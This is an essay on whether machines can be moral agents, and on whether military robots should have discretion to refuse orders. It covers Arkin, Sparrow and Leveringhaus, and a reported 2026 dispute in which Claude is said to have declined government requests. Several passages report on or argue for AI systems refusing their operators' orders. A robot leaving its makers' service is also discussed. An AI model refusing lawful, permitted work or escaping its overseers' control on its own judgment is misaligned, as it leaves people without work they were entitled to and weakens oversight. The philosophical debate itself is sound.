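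Orwell had a body like the other man's and was in danger too, so he had good reason to call the man "similar to yourself". Elsewhere in the essay he writes that men under fire are often so frightened that they wet their trousers. Zárdai includes vulnerability among the capacities of a responsible agent, which must know that it has something to lose. Engineers can give a robot damage sensors and make it protect itself, but if they can restore it from a backup, it has little to lose. Feeling pain seems unnecessary for responsibility, since some people are born unable to feel it and nobody excuses them from morality. They are still vulnerable, because an accident can cripple or kill them.

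### A past and a will

Orwell had come to Spain to shoot at Fascists, so sparing one went against his own commitment. A second story in the essay better shows how much a shared past can matter. Somebody stole a bundle of Orwell's cigars, and an officer decided that the thief was a poor, dark-skinned boy from Barcelona. The boy undressed for a search, which proved him innocent. Orwell took him to the cinema and gave him brandy and chocolate, but felt that nothing could erase his having half believed the accusation. Weeks later, Orwell's men surrounded Orwell because he had dragged a sentry towards a dangerous post, and the boy defended him more warmly than anyone else.

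Suppose engineers built a robot with a false memory of that search, and it defended Orwell just as warmly. It would not have forgiven him, because he had never wronged it. A functional description can cover how memories and commitments affect what an agent does, but it cannot guarantee that the remembered events happened. This need not exclude machines, since a robot could remember events it had actually experienced.

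People can also have desires about their own desires. Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, gives the example of a drug addict who craves the drug but also wants not to act on that craving. Frankfurt calls this second desire, about which desire to act on, a "second-order volition". He contrasts this addict with a "wanton", who follows his strongest craving without caring which one it is, and argues that a wanton is not a person.

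Engineers could easily program something with this structure. A recommendation system might track how strongly the goal of keeping people online influenced its choices, and reduce that goal's weight whenever that influence passed a limit. Few of us would say the system disapproved of itself. Gary Watson raised a related problem in 1975. A desire about a desire is still only a desire, so it isn't clear why it should have more authority than the desire it is about.

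Charles Taylor (1977), in *What Is Human Agency?*, argues that agency requires more than desires about desires. It also requires *strong evaluation*, which is judging desires as worthy or unworthy and not just as stronger or weaker. Someone choosing between two pastries gives one up only because she can't have both, whereas a man who resists an urge for revenge because he finds it petty would reject it even if it would do him no harm. Orwell reports no such judgment at Huesca, where he simply did not feel like shooting. Strong evaluation therefore can't be part of every moral decision, though his regret about the boy suggests he was capable of it.

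### Answering to others and refusing

The men who surrounded Orwell called him a Fascist and told him to let the sentry go. He shouted back, in bad Spanish, that soldiers had to obey orders. They treated him as someone who owed them a justification, and he accepted that he did. Being accountable in this way depends partly on an ability to give reasons and respond to criticism, which we can specify by function. It also depends on a status that others confer. Someone who imitates a judge perfectly still cannot sentence anyone, because nobody has appointed him. *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025) proposes a theory of moral agency that joins accounts based on an agent's capacities with accounts based on human practices. Zárdai adds that a fully human-like machine would need to be able to blame us as well as take blame.

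Zárdai uses another of Frankfurt's arguments to claim that an agent can refuse to do something even if it could not have done otherwise. If scientists had secretly put a chip in Orwell's brain before Huesca to stop him if he decided to shoot, the chip would have done nothing, because he decided not to. He could not have shot the man, but it would still have been Orwell who spared him. If this is right, a machine whose program fully determines its behaviour might also refuse something for reasons of its own.

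Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz have built a robot that can refuse some orders. In a 2015 demonstration, a person told the small robot to walk off the edge of a table. It declined because there was no support ahead, then agreed when the person promised to catch it. The robot checks orders against conditions that its programmers chose, such as whether it is able to obey and whether obeying would break a norm. Orwell had no such preset condition to follow when he decided not to shoot an enemy soldier who was holding up his trousers as he ran.

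| Component | What would count as a machine's having it |
|---|---|
| Perceiving what matters | In scenes that nobody has simplified for it, it picks out details that its makers overlooked and that competent people then recognise as important. |
| Concern | It attends to somebody's welfare without instructions and at some cost to its other goals. |
| A vulnerable body | Damage can set it back permanently, and it takes this into account. |
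| A past and commitments | It remembers what it has really done, and keeps promises that it would now be convenient to break. |
| Evaluating its desires | It judges one of its trained aims unworthy, such as pleasing people by flattery, and resists that aim even when flattery earns a reward. |
| Owing reasons | People have good grounds to take complaints to the machine itself, and it gives them the reasons it acted on. |
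| Refusal | It declines an order that no stored rule forbids, and can give a good reason. |

### Three designs

DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, sets four conditions for a moral agent: embodiment, learning, empathy and a teleology towards the good. The last means that the agent aims at the good rather than doing good by accident. Learning must change how the robot makes decisions, as well as what information it has. Empathy requires it to recognise that others have their own thoughts and needs, and a robot that rushes to help must be able to tell a toddler from a magazine rack. The body need not resemble ours and can be spread over several places, as long as the robot's decisions affect the physical world. DeBaets's robot could therefore be much less vulnerable than Orwell.

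DeBaets thinks a moral agent does not need great intelligence, complete freedom, human-like consciousness or a soul. She accuses Searle and other critics of demanding a vague "something" that machines by definition cannot have. She says her own conditions are probably achievable, because robots already met each of them in a rudimentary form. That was a bold claim to make about empathy in 2014. Her best example was Kismet, a robot that cowered when people shouted at it. This shows that Kismet could react to a tone of voice, but not that it recognised anybody's needs.

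Two of DeBaets's conditions are also in tension. A robot that could learn to rewrite its own goals might stop aiming at the good, so she wants it to keep some of the goals its designers gave it. But if its designers have fixed its deepest aims, the robot can't reject them as unworthy in the way Taylor describes. People have some fixed aims too. Few parents could decide to stop caring about their children, for example, but they can still ask whether they should.

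Bertram Malle, a psychologist, and Matthias Scheutz start from what morally competent people do. In *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (2014), they propose four components: a system of norms and the language to discuss them, moral cognition and affect, moral decision-making and action, and moral communication. A hospital robot with all four could identify which norms apply on the ward, work out whether a nurse who broke one had meant to, decide what to do itself, and explain its decision afterwards. Their model covers the obligation to give others reasons better than DeBaets's list does, but it doesn't require a life history or a vulnerable body. Malle and Scheutz can reasonably leave these out, because they want robots that function well among people, whether or not the robots are full moral agents.

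In *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, Stenseke (2022) goes further and implements a design in software. Like Howard, he wants machines to learn virtues. He represents each virtue as a disposition to act, and *eudaimonia*, Aristotle's word for flourishing, as a reward. He uses "practical wisdom" to mean a learning system that strengthens a virtue when the act it produced increases the agent's eudaimonia, and weakens the virtue when the act reduces eudaimonia.

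The agents live in a simulation called BridgeWorld. A hundred of them share an island with no food, and each day every agent crosses a bridge to one of four other islands, only one of which has food. Each agent has a 10 per cent chance of falling into the water on the way. Agents can ask each other where the food is, call for help and beg. Their honesty, generosity and courage are numbers between −1 and 1. An agent that knows where the food is tells the truth if its honesty is above 0. An agent shares its food if its generosity is above 0, and attempts a rescue if its courage is greater than the strength of the current, *s*, which also lies between −1 and 1.

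If a rescue fails, the rescuer drowns too. The chance of success falls from certainty at *s* = −1 to zero at *s* = 1, so if it falls evenly, it is (1 − *s*)/2. Without a rescue attempt one agent dies, and with one the expected number of deaths is

2 × (1 − (1 − *s*)/2) = 1 + *s*.

An attempt therefore saves lives on average only when *s* is below 0. If all the agents are equally brave, a courage of exactly 0 saves the most lives. Aristotle thought courage was a mean between cowardice and recklessness, and he is right in BridgeWorld because of how the simulation sets the odds.

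Stenseke compared three ideas of flourishing. Some agents sought only their own survival, some sought praise and avoided blame, and some had a mixture of selfish and selfless aims. In some runs, agents could also copy the virtues of a more successful agent with the same aim. New agents replaced the dead, usually inheriting the average of two other agents' virtues. The figures below come from ten runs of 1,000 days each. They show the average number of deaths a day divided by five, so 1.80 means about nine deaths a day, and lower is better.

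| What the agents sought | Deaths without copying | Deaths with copying |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no learning) | 2.45 | Not tested |
| Their own survival | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| Praise | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| A mixture of selfish and selfless aims | 1.84 | 1.80 |

Agents that learned to be selfish died more often than agents that learned nothing, because nobody rescued or fed them. Praise helped only slightly, partly because it encouraged reckless rescues. Selfish agents fared much worse when they copied successful agents. Learning and good examples therefore helped only when the agents had a suitable aim, and Stenseke chose their aims.

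Stenseke rejects the objection that this is only consequentialism with learning added, because outcomes guide the training but the agent's character produces its actions. That is true, although each agent's character consists of three numbers. The larger gap is in perception. The simulation classifies each situation for the agents, and a drowning always involves courage and never honesty. Stenseke acknowledges that real situations are much harder to classify and that his agents never face a conflict between virtues. BridgeWorld therefore shows that software can learn useful dispositions, but its agents never have to work out what kind of situation they are in, as Orwell did when he noticed the trousers.

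### The dilemma about function

A critic of the thick model can now argue as follows:

1. Either we can specify a component completely by its function, or we can't.
2. If we can, a machine could in principle have it.
3. If we can't, two agents could act alike in all circumstances although only one of them had it.
4. So each component is either something a machine could have or something that makes no difference to what an agent does.

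One reply is that what is possible in principle may still be very hard to achieve in practice. We know what a heart does, but engineers have spent decades trying to build a lasting replacement. Only something very like a living animal may be able to care about others as steadily as people do. This is a reason to doubt predictions about moral machines, but it doesn't show that they are impossible.

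Zárdai offers a different reply, based on an implant that improved people's scores in memory tests by 37 per cent. He thinks it worked partly because researchers had fitted it to each person's own patterns of brain activity, and infers that the way a system processes information matters. A machine that works differently from us might match our conduct so far and then depart from it in a new situation. This is a serious concern for anyone who relies on test results, but his reply doesn't escape the dilemma, because an agent that would behave differently in new situations has a different function.

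The defender does better to accept the conclusion but deny that it is damaging. A perfect forgery of a banknote buys whatever a real one buys, but its origin still makes it a forgery. Similarly, the boy could forgive Orwell and the robot with a false memory could not, even if they would always act alike. A component can therefore matter without affecting conduct. But a robot that worked alongside people for ten years would have a real past, and those people might come to hold it answerable. On this reply, the thick model excludes a robot fresh from the factory with somebody else's memories, but it doesn't exclude machines in general.

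Felt concern is the component that machines might never have. If asked what difference it makes, a defender of the thicker model can cite St Amant and colleagues' example of John, a man who cannot care about anything, and say that we want others really to care. This answers DeBaets's complaint about a vague "something", because the defender has said what is missing. But we may want feeling from other people even if moral judgement doesn't need it. To exclude an unfeeling machine, the defender still has to show that judgement without feeling is defective as judgement, a claim Semler disputes.

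### Testing the model on people

A model of human agency should describe people accurately, and some well-known experiments suggest that a thick model makes them seem better than they are. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson reported a study of students training for the priesthood. Each student walked to another building to give a talk and passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students who had time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those who believed they were late. Some were going to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, but this made no significant difference to whether they helped.

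Refusal also depends on circumstances. Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give another man increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. In the version he published in 1963, 26 of 40 continued to the strongest shock. In a later version, the volunteer sat with two actors who refused to go on, and 4 of 40 continued to the end.

*Situationists*, such as the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris, conclude from experiments like these that circumstances explain much of what we usually attribute to character. Later researchers failed to reproduce one such result, Alice Isen and Paula Levin's 1972 report that 14 of 16 people who found a coin in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, against 1 of 25 who found nothing. The results on hurry and obedience are harder to dismiss. Orwell made a similar observation about the boy who defended him, saying that in Spain in 1936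 "generous feelings and gestures were easier than they ordinarily are", and that in normal circumstances the two could never have been on good terms again.

The thick model should require moral agents to have certain abilities, even if they do not always use them. If it required them to see what mattered and act on it reliably, most of the hurried students would not qualify. Followers of Aristotle can fairly answer that virtue is rare, but bad people are moral agents too, and the model has to include them. A student who hurried past the man could still realise that evening that he should have stopped, feel ashamed and explain himself to a friend. If one failure doesn't show that he lacked the ability, designers can say the same of a machine.

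The model also has to include people who lack some of its components. DeBaets points out that people with developmental disabilities who do not speak can still lead fully moral lives, though they may never put an evaluation of their desires into words. Someone with severe amnesia has lost much of their life history but can still be kind or cruel. A moral agent therefore seems to need enough of these components, but not necessarily all of them. This makes the model more plausible, but it also leaves no precise threshold for a machine to meet.

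### A machine that people could wrong

The more of these components a machine had, the harder it would be to treat it as equipment. Diamond (1978), in *Eating Meat and Eating People*, reports Peter Singer and Tom Regan's argument about animals. If animals' inability to speak justified treating them worse, it would also justify treating human beings who cannot speak in the same way. We refuse to do that, so the inability to speak cannot be the justification. By the same reasoning, if concern, fear and having something to lose give a human being a claim on us, we would need a reason to deny that claim to a machine that had them too. Diamond doubts that our concern for others rests on a list of their capacities, but many people who build and regulate machines are likely to argue as Singer and Regan do.

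Zárdai uses the thick model to argue that nobody should build a war machine that could answer for killing people. Such a machine would need to care, fear and suffer, and it would be cruel to create it only to send it into battle. Human soldiers can have other purposes, such as supporting a family or starting a business afterwards, whereas the machine would have a "barren one-dimensional life". It might also become bored or frightened or want to run away, so its makers would lose some of the advantages they wanted from a machine.

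The argument depends on Zárdai's assumption that a machine with all the other capacities would also be conscious. If Semler is right, engineers could build a moral agent that felt nothing, and it might not be a moral patient. But anyone who thinks a machine must feel concern to be a moral agent has to accept that a machine which met this requirement could suffer. For them, a robot carer that was a real moral agent would raise much the same problem as a robot soldier, though in a milder form.

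A robot's makers might reply that they would design it to enjoy serving. People already breed guide dogs for a working life, and most of us accept this if the dogs are well and happy. But a robot that evaluated its own desires could ask, as a guide dog cannot, whether its wish to please is worthy of it, and might decide to leave. If its makers prevented it from leaving, they would hold a moral agent in service against its will. If they made it unable to consider leaving, they would remove part of what a moral agent needs under the thick model.

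## The case for and against moral discretion in military robots

Ronald Arkin's case for armed robots does not need a machine that cares about anyone or could decide to leave the army. It needs only a machine that behaves better than the soldiers it replaces:

1. Soldiers sometimes break the laws of war.
2. They often do so because of fear, anger or exhaustion, which would not affect a robot.
3. So a well-designed robot could obey the laws of war more reliably than soldiers do.
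4. If it did, sending it would be ethically better than sending soldiers.

*Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) lists the advantages Arkin expects from military robots. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can take more risks to make sure of a target before firing. It will have better sensors, combine information from many sources faster and lack some human biases. Arkin also suggests that robots working alongside soldiers could report crimes the soldiers commit.

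His evidence about soldiers comes from the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team IV, which anonymously surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq in 2006.

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
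| Would risk their own safety to help a non-combatant in danger | 25% | 24% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 55% | 40% |
| Had hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 4% | 7% |
| Had damaged Iraqi property unnecessarily | 9% | 12% |
| Had faced an ethical situation in which they did not know what to do | 28% | 31% |

These figures are alarming, but most of them concern attitudes, and the misconduct that troops admitted to was much less serious than murder. The true rates may be higher, since people hide misconduct even in anonymous surveys. Very angry troops were about twice as likely to have mistreated civilians as those with little anger, which gives the second premise some support. But heavy fighting could cause both the anger and some of the mistreatment, so a force without anger might still mistreat people.

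The last row of the table shows that more than a quarter of the troops had not known what to do. This is awkward for Arkin, because a calm robot with a database of rules might do no better. The survey does not support the third premise, because it did not examine how robots would behave in the same situations.

Some of the advantages Arkin describes also apply to remotely piloted drones. A pilot in Nevada is in no danger from the people on her screen, so she does not need to shoot first. The main reasons for letting the machine choose its own targets are military. Sparrow explains that an enemy can attack the communication links, that submarines must stay silent near the enemy, and that air combat may leave only seconds for a decision. He adds that remote pilots get bored and tired, which does support Arkin's ethical argument.

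Sparrow thinks the fourth premise depends on the controversial theory that weapons should be judged by their results. Firing into a crowded market to hit one sniper doesn't become permissible just because the soldier kills fewer bystanders than his comrades usually do. Arkin can reply that a state at war has to send somebody or something, and should choose whichever will kill fewer innocent people. That is a good reason to prefer robots to soldiers, but only on missions that are permissible in the first place.

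Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis (2019), in *The Future of War*, go further than Arkin. They argue that if engineers can build "ethical" autonomous weapons, meaning ones that follow the laws of war and the rules of engagement, states should ban all other autonomous weapons and withdraw human soldiers. They set aside whether engineers can build such weapons.

Critics answer that cheap, expendable weapons would make it easier to start wars. Umbrello and colleagues reply that such weapons could also deter attacks, perhaps well enough to replace nuclear arsenals. But the threat they describe includes poisoning the enemy's streams and burning farms, which the laws of war forbid. A weapon that was ethical in their sense would refuse to do this, so it would be less of a deterrent to an enemy who knew that.

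### Three robots and a submarine

In September 1942 the German submarine U-156 sank the British liner *Laconia* in the South Atlantic. When the submarine's captain discovered that the ship had been carrying allied Italian prisoners of war, he began to rescue survivors. He took lifeboats in tow and displayed a Red Cross flag. The crew of an American bomber found them and radioed their base for instructions, and were ordered to sink the submarine. They attacked and killed some of the people in the lifeboats.

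People who argue for ethical military robots may have any of three machines in mind, and each would have handled this situation differently.

A *rule-bound* robot obeys limits that people have coded, as Arkin's governor does. Such a robot would have classified U-156 as an enemy submarine and checked whether any rule prohibited an attack. If its designers had thought of shipwrecked people, it would also have checked whether the expected deaths in the lifeboats exceeded a limit.

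A *specialist* robot makes its own judgements within one kind of task. One trained in anti-submarine warfare might have worked out that a rescue was under way and suggested following the submarine until the survivors were safe. But it would have obeyed a confirmed order to attack and could not have considered whether anybody should be hunting submarines.

A *fully discretionary* robot could have refused the order because it judged the attack wrong, whether or not a rule forbade it.

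The bomber's crew could also have refused, but they attacked. So giving a robot their abilities would not guarantee better behaviour, which is one reason Arkin prefers rule-bound robots. Howard's moral learners are closer to specialists. Umbrello and colleagues define an ethical weapon as rule-bound, but they also suggest that it could have free will, which only a fully discretionary robot would need.

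### Telling who is a target

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and to keep harm to civilians proportionate. The roboticist Noel Sharkey argues that robots lack the sensors and visual processing to do this. *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* (Bellaby, 2021) quotes his claim that cameras, infrared and radar might "tell us that something is human, but they could not tell us much else".

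Image recognition has improved a great deal since Sharkey first raised this objection, and a machine is now more likely to tell a rifle from a folded umbrella. Better recognition helps less with other examples that Sparrow gives. In many places men carry guns as a matter of honour. A tank may be decommissioned and sitting in a playground for children to climb on, and a foreign warship in enemy waters may be neutral and just passing through. Each looks like a target, and an attacker has to know something about the society or the politics to see that it isn't one.

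Bellaby describes "signature strikes", in which American drones have attacked unidentified people because their behaviour fitted a pattern associated with terrorism. He expects developers to try to let drones decide on such strikes themselves. A group of armed men driving to a wedding might fit the pattern, and a program that checked only the pattern would be working as designed if it attacked them.

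Judging proportionality is harder still. According to Sparrow, the number of civilian deaths an attacker may accept depends on what destroying the target would achieve, what other weapons are available, whether there will be another chance to attack and whether the attacker could achieve the same aim another way. Proportionality also depends largely on subjective estimates of value, according to a United Nations report cited by Umbrello and colleagues. They expect machines to become better than people at telling combatants from civilians, but that ability would not supply those estimates.

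This objection is very strong against a rule-bound robot in a counter-insurgency, but weaker where the context hardly varies. Sparrow agrees with Arkin that narrow domains make the problem much easier. He concludes that autonomous weapons are unlikely to be ethical against insurgents or infantry in cities for the foreseeable future, but might be ethical in limited roles against particular kinds of target. For example, there are very few civilian submarines, so an underwater robot would rarely mistake one for a warship.

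The *Laconia* incident shows that even this domain contains surprises. A specialist robot would cope with some of them, but people would still have to judge when a situation was beyond its training. A fully discretionary robot could by definition make the necessary judgements, so the objection to that proposal becomes a doubt about whether anyone can build one.

### The responsibility gap

Suppose an autonomous aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. It has not malfunctioned. It has calculated, perhaps, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow uses this example in *Killer Robots* (2007) to argue that using such weapons is unjust:

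1. To fight a war justly, people must be able to hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
2. If a weapon really chooses its own targets, blaming its programmers or its commander for its choices is unfair.
3. Nobody can hold the weapon itself responsible, because nobody can punish it.
4. So using such a weapon is unjust.

The programmers may have warned the army that the machine would sometimes attack the wrong people. If it learns from experience, they also cannot predict everything it will do. Sparrow compares them to parents whose children have grown up. The commander gave the order to deploy the machine but did not choose its target. Sparrow thinks punishment has to make the offender suffer, and that we cannot imagine a machine suffering unless it is much more like a person than anything engineers are planning.

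Bellaby disagrees, arguing that programmers and commanders remain responsible for everything done by a machine that is autonomous only in the engineers' sense, because it works within limits they have set. He objects to such a machine because they would have to take the blame, and perhaps the punishment, for decisions they could neither control nor reasonably predict.

Neither argument accounts for the fact that people are often held responsible for the risks they take. If a commander knows that a robot attacks surrendering soldiers once in every thousand encounters and sends it out anyway, we can fairly blame him for taking that risk, just as we blame a drunk driver who did not choose his victim. This closes most of the responsibility gap. But the commander was at most reckless, whereas a soldier who deliberately shot the same people would be a murderer, so the victims' families could reasonably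 feel that nobody had been held responsible for the murder.

The responsibility gap is narrowest for a rule-bound robot, because people chose its rules and can check which one it applied. The gap is widest for a specialist robot that has learned its judgements. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but too immature to be fully responsible for what they do. A robot with full moral discretion might be responsible for its own acts, as an adult soldier can be.

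*Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in The Gradient, considers whether engineers could make robots punishable. The answer depends largely on what punishment is for. If it is meant to prevent another offence, Arkin's guilt variable already does this by shutting down the robot's weapons, and engineers can correct the software in every copy. If it is meant to express condemnation, the robot must be able to understand what it is being condemned for, which rules out the governor but perhaps not every future machine. If it must cause suffering, as Sparrow thinks, engineers would have to build a robot that could suffer. This would close the responsibility gap by creating a new victim, which Zárdai warns against.

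Umbrello and colleagues offer a different reply, taken from Joseph Nadeau. They argue that people can seldom reason logically, and often act first and invent their reasons afterwards, which makes them less free and less to blame than we think. A machine built around a theorem prover or a neural network would act on reasons in its program every time, so it could be free and responsible.

This reply undermines one of the arguments for military robots. If soldiers are rarely responsible for what they do, they are rarely guilty of the war crimes cited as a reason to replace them with robots. The reply also assumes that whatever starts an action inside a program is a reason. By that standard the coin-sorting machine acts for reasons too, yet nobody holds it responsible for what it does.

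### Respect for the enemy

The arguments so far would be much weaker if robots made few mistakes and someone was always accountable for them. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow looks for an objection that would still hold in that case. He starts from Thomas Nagel's *War and Massacre* (1972), which explains why the distinction between soldiers and civilians matters. Nagel holds that hostility towards a person should respond to something about that person, so that one could in principle justify it to him. A soldier can tell a man throwing grenades at him that he must be stopped, but nobody could justify the bombing of Hiroshima to its people by saying that they had to die to give their government an incentive to surrender.

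On this view, even killing involves a relationship between two people, and Sparrow argues that an autonomous weapon breaks it. When a robot picks out a man and shoots him, nobody has considered whether to kill *him*. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons fails to respect the humanity of the enemy, including soldiers who are legitimate targets.

Sparrow sees that this depends on who does the killing. If the robot does it, the victim is killed by something that cannot respect anyone. If the robot is only a means, like a missile, then the person who sent it does the killing, and that person can have the right attitude to the enemy in general. The question would then be what sending a robot expresses. Sparrow thinks this is partly a matter of convention, as with the treatment of corpses. Societies differ in how they show respect for the dead, but within a society it matters a great deal whether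 people show it. He thinks this weaker argument is enough to justify demanding a ban.

Only the weaker argument seems to apply to a rule-bound robot, because it looks like a means of killing. A fully discretionary robot would itself be the killer, but it might also be capable of respect if it could recognise its victim as a person. Sparrow's stronger argument therefore works best against specialist robots, which may choose enough to count as the killers without being able to respect anyone. Purves and colleagues' improved landmine raised the same difficulty.

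Anyone who makes the weaker argument has to explain why artillery is acceptable, since gunners who shell a trench from ten miles away do not consider each man in it either. Sparrow could reply that the gunners at least decide to shell that trench, whereas a commander who sends out a robot may not know where or whom it will attack. This difference is real, but it is smaller in narrow domains, where the commander knows roughly what the robot will find.

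### The possibility of not shooting

Alex Leveringhaus is concerned more with the chance that a victim will be spared than with how the victim dies. In *Ethics and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), he argues that human agency in war is worth keeping because a person who is about to kill can always decide not to. Once an army has programmed a robot and sent it out, nobody is present who could change their mind.

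Arkin's comparison omits this because it counts only violations of the law. Suppose that during a campaign soldiers unlawfully kill 10 civilians and spare 50 enemies whom they could lawfully have shot. Robots on the same campaign kill 2 civilians and spare none of those enemies. By Arkin's standard the robots are clearly better because they kill 8 fewer civilians, but they also kill 50 people whom the soldiers would have spared.

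Some of the men the soldiers spared would have gone on to kill others, so those 50 deaths are not simply a loss. Orwell's messenger may have delivered an order that got Republicans killed. Someone who judges war only by military results might even call the soldiers' mercy a defect. Leveringhaus also has to claim that war is better when mercy is possible, and many people who have read Orwell will be drawn to that idea.

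A designer could make a rule-bound robot hold its fire more often than soldiers do. Arkin's governor, which permits an attack only when one is obligatory, might spare far more than 50 people. Leveringhaus can answer that designers chose this restraint in an office before anyone had seen the enemy. But the dead man's family and the man who lived might not care where the decision was made.

Missiles raise a similar problem for Leveringhaus, since nobody can show mercy once a missile can no longer be recalled. He can reply that a person at least chose the target shortly before firing. A robot with full moral discretion would meet his objection more directly, because it could decide not to shoot. He could still insist on *human* agency, but he would then have to explain why mercy is worth less when a machine really grants it.

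### What planners come to call ethical

Elke Schwarz thinks the main danger is to the people who use these systems. In *Death Machines* (2018) and later work, she argues that treating ethics as something to program changes how soldiers and planners understand it, so that whether to kill someone becomes a technical problem with a correct solution. An operator working within a fast digital system also has little time or authority to disagree with it, so she gets less practice at making moral judgements.

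In Arkin's scenarios, the deaths of the people in the taxi appear in a column headed "low" damage, and an officer who works with that table every day may come to think of them only in that way. If the program permits an attack, he may feel that the moral question is settled.

Still, military planners were using such numbers long before robots could. Marc Garlasco, who helped the Pentagon choose targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, has described a rule that strikes expected to kill more than 30 civilians needed approval from the top of the government. Officers could easily come to see 29 expected deaths as acceptable. This supports Schwarz's view that procedures shape what people count as ethical, but it also suggests that autonomous weapons would intensify an old habit. A limit can also restrain people, since without it planners might not have counted the civilians at all.

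Schwarz's argument applies most clearly to rule-bound robots, because officers might mistake a robot's approval for moral approval. It also applies to specialist robots, because officers can more easily defer to a machine with a good record. A fully discretionary robot that refused orders and gave its reasons might instead make officers think again, unless they handed the thinking over to it. Her claim is partly a prediction about human behaviour, and testing it would require comparing how officers judge the same attacks with and without such systems.

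### Whether an army could want a robot that refuses

Human soldiers can already refuse orders, and armies officially want them to refuse some. American soldiers have a duty to disobey plainly unlawful orders. At My Lai in 1968, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between American troops and a group of Vietnamese villagers, and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked the villagers. Many people treated him as a traitor for years before the army gave him the Soldier's Medal for intervening, in 1998.

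A rule-bound robot at My Lai could have refused to shoot the villagers. But it would not have landed between them and the American troops, as the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson did, unless someone had written a rule about stopping its own side, and it isn't obvious that any army would want to write one.

Bellaby doubts that an army could use a weapon with real autonomy. Such a weapon could think about its instructions and disagree with them, so commanders would find it too unpredictable. If its makers guaranteed that it would always agree, they would have taken its autonomy away. His argument implies that if a robot refuses only what its commanders would have forbidden, they can forbid those things in its code, but if it refuses anything else, it will sometimes fail to carry out an operation that they consider lawful and necessary.

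The first half of this argument is hasty because commanders cannot list in advance everything they would forbid if they saw it. People planning anti-submarine patrols in 1942, for example, had probably not written a rule about a submarine towing lifeboats. An army might therefore want a robot that would refuse any order its commanders would later be ashamed of. If the robot's judgement was good, that would be worth a few inconvenient refusals.

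Mass production makes bad judgement more dangerous. When one soldier wrongly refuses an order, his unit loses one soldier, but a thousand robots running the same software may all refuse in the middle of the same battle. An enemy who found out what made them refuse could also stage it, just as messengers might hold up their trousers to avoid being shot.

One compromise is to let the robot refuse to attack but forbid it to attack without an order. The worst mistake it could make with this discretion would be to hold its fire when it should attack. That is safer than letting it attack on its own judgment, though it could still be fatal to people the robot was supposed to protect. Anthropic's constitution takes a similar approach with Claude.

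Citizens may have a better reason than generals to want robots that can refuse orders. Soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on a crowd, while robots whose rules the government controls would obey. Programmers could code a ban on attacking the country's own people, but a government planning such an attack might have the ban removed first, and then only a robot with some judgement of its own could refuse.

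### Refusals in court

The United States government and Anthropic have disputed for much of 2026 whether a military supplier's AI may refuse. Anthropic's terms prohibit using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow any lawful use, and when it refused, he moved to label it a supply chain risk.

In August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic and called the government's measures "illegal and baseless" (TechRadar, *'Illegal and baseless': US judge blocks the Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic*). The law in her case is about adversaries who might sabotage government systems. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel exclusion under a different, broader law (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

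PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece, says the court record describes Claude itself turning down some government requests, including ones about threat assessments and intercepted material describing violence. Officials argued, without accusing Anthropic of sabotage, that commanders could not be certain the model would do a lawful task when needed. The court accepted this as a security concern.

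Claude's refusals do not show that it has moral discretion, since training can produce refusals that are merely cautious or mistaken. The Pentagon's reaction is still good evidence of what the US military wants. The Pentagon objected to uncertainty about whether Claude would perform lawful tasks, and any robot with real discretion would create such uncertainty.

Anthropic says it limits the use of its models in weapons because current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without people. Like Sharkey's objection, this one would weaken as models improved, whereas Sparrow's and Leveringhaus's would not. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, the company also wants humans to make the final decision to use force. Other developers have relaxed their rules. OpenAI removed a general ban on military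 uses from its policies in January 2024 but kept its ban on weapons, and in February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

### American policy on human judgement

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon also requires that weapons perform reliably under realistic conditions and that people follow the law of war when using them.

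Michael Horowitz, then the official in charge of the policy, told reporters that the directive on autonomous weapons "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense reported. Human Rights Watch (2023) complains that the directive never explains what an appropriate level of judgement is or who decides. A commander might meet the requirement by choosing the area and the kind of target, and then leave each attack to the robot. Campaigners want "meaningful human control", a phrase that also appears in British defence policy, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The phrase in NATO's principles is "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

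In June 2026 Donald Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by early September. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) discussed the directive in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, and it is unclear whether the department met the deadline. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also bears on discretion. It requires military AI to be "steerable", meaning that people can shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives. It also requires that no company be able to prevent the use of a system that troops depend on.

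The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads the memorandum as an instruction to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A rule-bound robot or a specialist could satisfy these requirements, but not a robot that could reject its objectives.

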